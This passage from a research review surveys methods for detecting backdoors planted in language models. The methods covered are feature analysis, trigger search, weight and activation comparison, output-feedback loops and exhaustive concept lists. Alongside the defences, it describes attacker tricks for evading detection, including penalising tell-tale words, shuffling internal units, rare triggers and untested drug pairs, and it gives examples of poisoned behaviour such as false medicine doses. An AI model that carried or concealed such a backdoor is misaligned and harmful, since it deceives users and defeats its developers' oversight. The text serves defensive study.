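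Later work examined the internal activations of models with planted triggers. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into separate features, and found features that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. However, some of the features that detected the trigger did not control the response, so finding one does not necessarily provide a way to stop the behaviour. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) measured how strongly such features interact at each token in a model with 33 million parameters. The interactions were stronger than usual on the trigger tokens and some tokens of the planted reply, even though the researchers had trained their analysis tool without examples of the backdoor. In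 both studies, the researchers supplied the triggered text.

Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known bad behaviour and searched for its unknown trigger. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their method finds a change to the activations that makes the model carry out the behaviour without the trigger, then compares that change with features whose meaning is known. If the change resembles a feature for a certain date, that date is a likely trigger. The method recovered triggers in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to train the poisoned model to infer and output its own trigger.

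### Comparing a model with another one

The search becomes easier if the suspect is a fine-tuned version of a public model, because the searcher can ask what the fine-tuning changed. Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and compared several ways of doing this. Their most successful method looks only at the weights:

1. Subtract the original model's weight matrices from the suspect's.
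2. Find the few directions in which each difference is largest.
3. Estimate how a push in each direction would change the model's output, and list the words it would make more likely.

If fine-tuning has taught a model to bring up whales, "whale" should appear near the top. In 11 of 12 versions of the five backdoors, a word that named the planted behaviour was among the first ten.

Two of the backdoors had natural triggers. One made the model mention whales whenever a question was about classical music, and the other was the copy of the Musk backdoor. In their basic versions, a whale word ranked fourth on the list for the whale model, and a word of negative judgement, such as "reckless", ranked 20th on the list for the Musk model. A related method looked for the trigger instead of the behaviour, by checking which words matched the changes in the matrices that read the model's internal state.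 It ranked a musical word second for the whale model and "Musk" first for the Musk model.

Those rankings show only what the fine-tuning data was about. The method also ranked the trigger words highly in control models, which the researchers had trained on the same questions with normal answers. A searcher would therefore have to ask the suspect model about each candidate and examine the answers, but a list headed by "Musk" leaves far fewer subjects to check.

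Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried a variant of the leak that Bullwinkel and colleagues had used. They ranked words by how much more often they appeared in 2,000 free outputs of the suspect model than in those of the original. No trigger word ranked higher than 2,950th for any of the backdoors.

An attacker who controls the training can evade each type of comparison. The researchers hid a backdoor from methods that compare outputs or activations on ordinary text by penalising words such as "reckless" whenever they became likely on prompts without the trigger. For one of these methods, the best word for the Musk backdoor fell from 116th place to 31,740th. The weight comparison still worked, but it failed on a different backdoor, the whale one, when the researchers shuffled the network's internal units without changing its behaviour. The whale word dropped from first place to 101st. None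 of the methods worked against both tricks. Hughes and colleagues tried a similar disguise, training poisoned models to match the original on clean inputs. This hid many of the backdoors that changed the model's tone, but mostly prevented the harmful-request backdoors from forming.

Someone who can only add documents to the training data cannot use these tricks, but the comparison may still miss their backdoor. In each of these models, between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, so the backdoor made up much of what had changed. In a large fine-tuning set with little poison, legitimate changes would probably dominate the list. If the poison entered in pretraining, the original model already contains it, so comparing the two versions may not reveal it.

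Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, avoid the need for the original model. They take any public model that they assume to be clean, and fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's. They then give both models new prompts and measure the remaining difference, adding it up over all layers ℓ:

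s(x) = Σ ‖h_ref(x) − h_sus(x)‖

Here h_ref and h_sus are the activations of the reference and suspect models at one layer. The 10,000 prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, and the score should rise sharply for inputs near the trigger.

They tested this on 518 groups of ten prompts on varied subjects and ranked the groups by average score. One backdoor made the model quote Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, when a user was obsessively enthusiastic about the books, but not when the user merely mentioned them. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, ranking by this difference scored 0.48, compared with 0.18 for a random order. A variant that compares only the directions of the two models' activation vectors, not their lengths, scored 0.78. Another backdoor activated only when a user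 both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. For that backdoor, the two methods scored 0.63 and 0.62, compared with 0.31 for a random order.

These results are encouraging because the tester could find the trigger with prompts that were only close to it. A language model given no information about the backdoors wrote most of the prompts, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, which is plausible for Harry Potter but not for an obscure medicine. Unpoisoned models also differ in how much they have learned about obscure subjects, so a high score for a rare medicine might mean only that the suspect model was trained on more text about it than the reference model was.

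### Feeding a model's output back to it

A user who can only send text to a model and read its answers has fewer options. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (August 2026) tested one that takes very little computation. They gave a model an ordinary prompt, sent its answer back as the next prompt, and repeated this up to ten times. They expected the text to drift towards whatever the model had seen in fine-tuning.

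The researchers fine-tuned six models with 3 billion to 15 billion parameters to answer certain malicious requests with fixed warning labels that a program could recognise. Starting from 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for a joke or a coffee recipe, the search loop set off a backdoor in five of the six models. In one model, "Can you help me?" led to the question "what kind of data are you working with?" and, three steps later, to a planted reply about stolen data.

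A tester needs just one chain to succeed, and 23 of the 120 did. If each chain has a 5% chance of success and the chains are independent, at least one of 20 will succeed 64% of the time. Repeating the same prompt ten times, without feeding anything back, succeeded for one of the 120 pairs of prompt and model. The loop also raised two false alarms on a clean Llama model, which drifted into talking about surveillance cameras in one chain and a science-fiction plot in the other. Stopping after four steps avoided both false alarms and still caught the same five models.

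The search may fail when poisoned examples are rare, because it relies on chains drifting towards the training data. In these models, 80% of the 2,000 fine-tuning examples were poisoned, so this drift led to the poison. If one page in a million were poisoned, a chain would almost always drift somewhere else. The tester must also recognise a bad answer, which is easy when it is a fixed label but hard when it is a slightly excessive dose.

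### Testing from a list of concepts

All of these searches are meant to identify the trigger. A tester can sometimes skip that step by asking about every plausible trigger. For example, a developer could list 50,000 drug and disease names and write 20 questions about each, covering doses, side effects, use in pregnancy and similar topics. The resulting 1 million prompts would test every name on the list equally, however rarely users ask about it.

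Random testing is much less efficient for this purpose. The invented medicine from the first section received one query in 10 million, so a tester needed about 30 million random prompts for a 95% chance of reaching it once. Reaching all the names is harder still. If each of the 50,000 had the same region mass p, the chance of missing at least one of them after n random prompts would be at most

50,000 × e^(−np)

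To bring this down to 5%, np has to be about 13.8, which means 138 million prompts.

| Method | Prompts | What the tester reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 30 million | One particular medicine, with a 95% chance |
| Random prompts | 138 million | All 50,000 names at least once, with a 95% chance |
| List | 1 million | All 50,000 names, 20 times each |

Asking 20 questions also helps find backdoors that work only some of the time. Even with an attack success rate of 14%, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 20 answers will be bad. However, the tester will find a fault confined to one kind of question, such as doses for infants, only if one of the 20 questions is of that kind.

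Checking a million answers at a minute each would take one person more than eight working years, so a program would have to do most of the checking. Grouping the answers by name makes the program's mistakes easier to handle. If it wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms, spread over 50,000 names. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one good name collects three or more flags is only about 6%. A poisoned medicine might collect 20. The developer could ignore single flags and send only names with several flags to an expert.

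In practice the mistakes would not be independent. Models are unreliable on obscure medicines, so accidental errors would also cluster, and an expert would still have to examine them. That work would at least be useful, since patients are better off if the developer corrects a wrong dose, whatever its origin.

The same approach would suit other subjects. A list of company names, placed in file paths, would have reached the trigger that worked so well on the poisoned agents. A list of public figures would have reached the Musk backdoor, and the spread from Biden to Obama suggests that a list may work even without the exact name. But no study described here has tested a list of this size on a model with dormant poison. Haselhorst and colleagues came closest with a set of 518 groups, but they ranked the groups by activations and did not judge the answers.

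An attacker can make random testing less likely to find the trigger by choosing a rarer subject. Choosing a rarer medicine doesn't help if the developer tests every medicine on a list, but the tests will miss anything not on that list, such as a medicine too new for the catalogue or a local name the developer left out.

There are too many combinations of names to test them all. The 50,000 names form about 1.25 billion pairs, and asking 20 questions about each pair would take 25 billion prompts. But a test that asked about each drug separately would miss a false claim that two particular drugs are safe together. A developer could test only the pairs that doctors commonly prescribe together, but an attacker might choose a different pair. Some triggers do not depend on the subject of a question. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) is about backdoors that respond to who is speaking, and it mentions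 others that respond to short strings scattered through a conversation, or to fine-tuning of the model. A tester who asks one question at a time, always as the same anonymous user, would not set off any of these.

Checking the model's answers may be the hardest part. The knowledge graph that Alber and colleagues used contained no doses, so it could not be used to check them. A second language model could check the answers, but it might judge a false one correct if it had been trained on the same web pages. A developer can look up a medicine in a pharmacology handbook, but many obscure subjects have no such reference, so a tester could ask the right question and not recognise that the answer is false.
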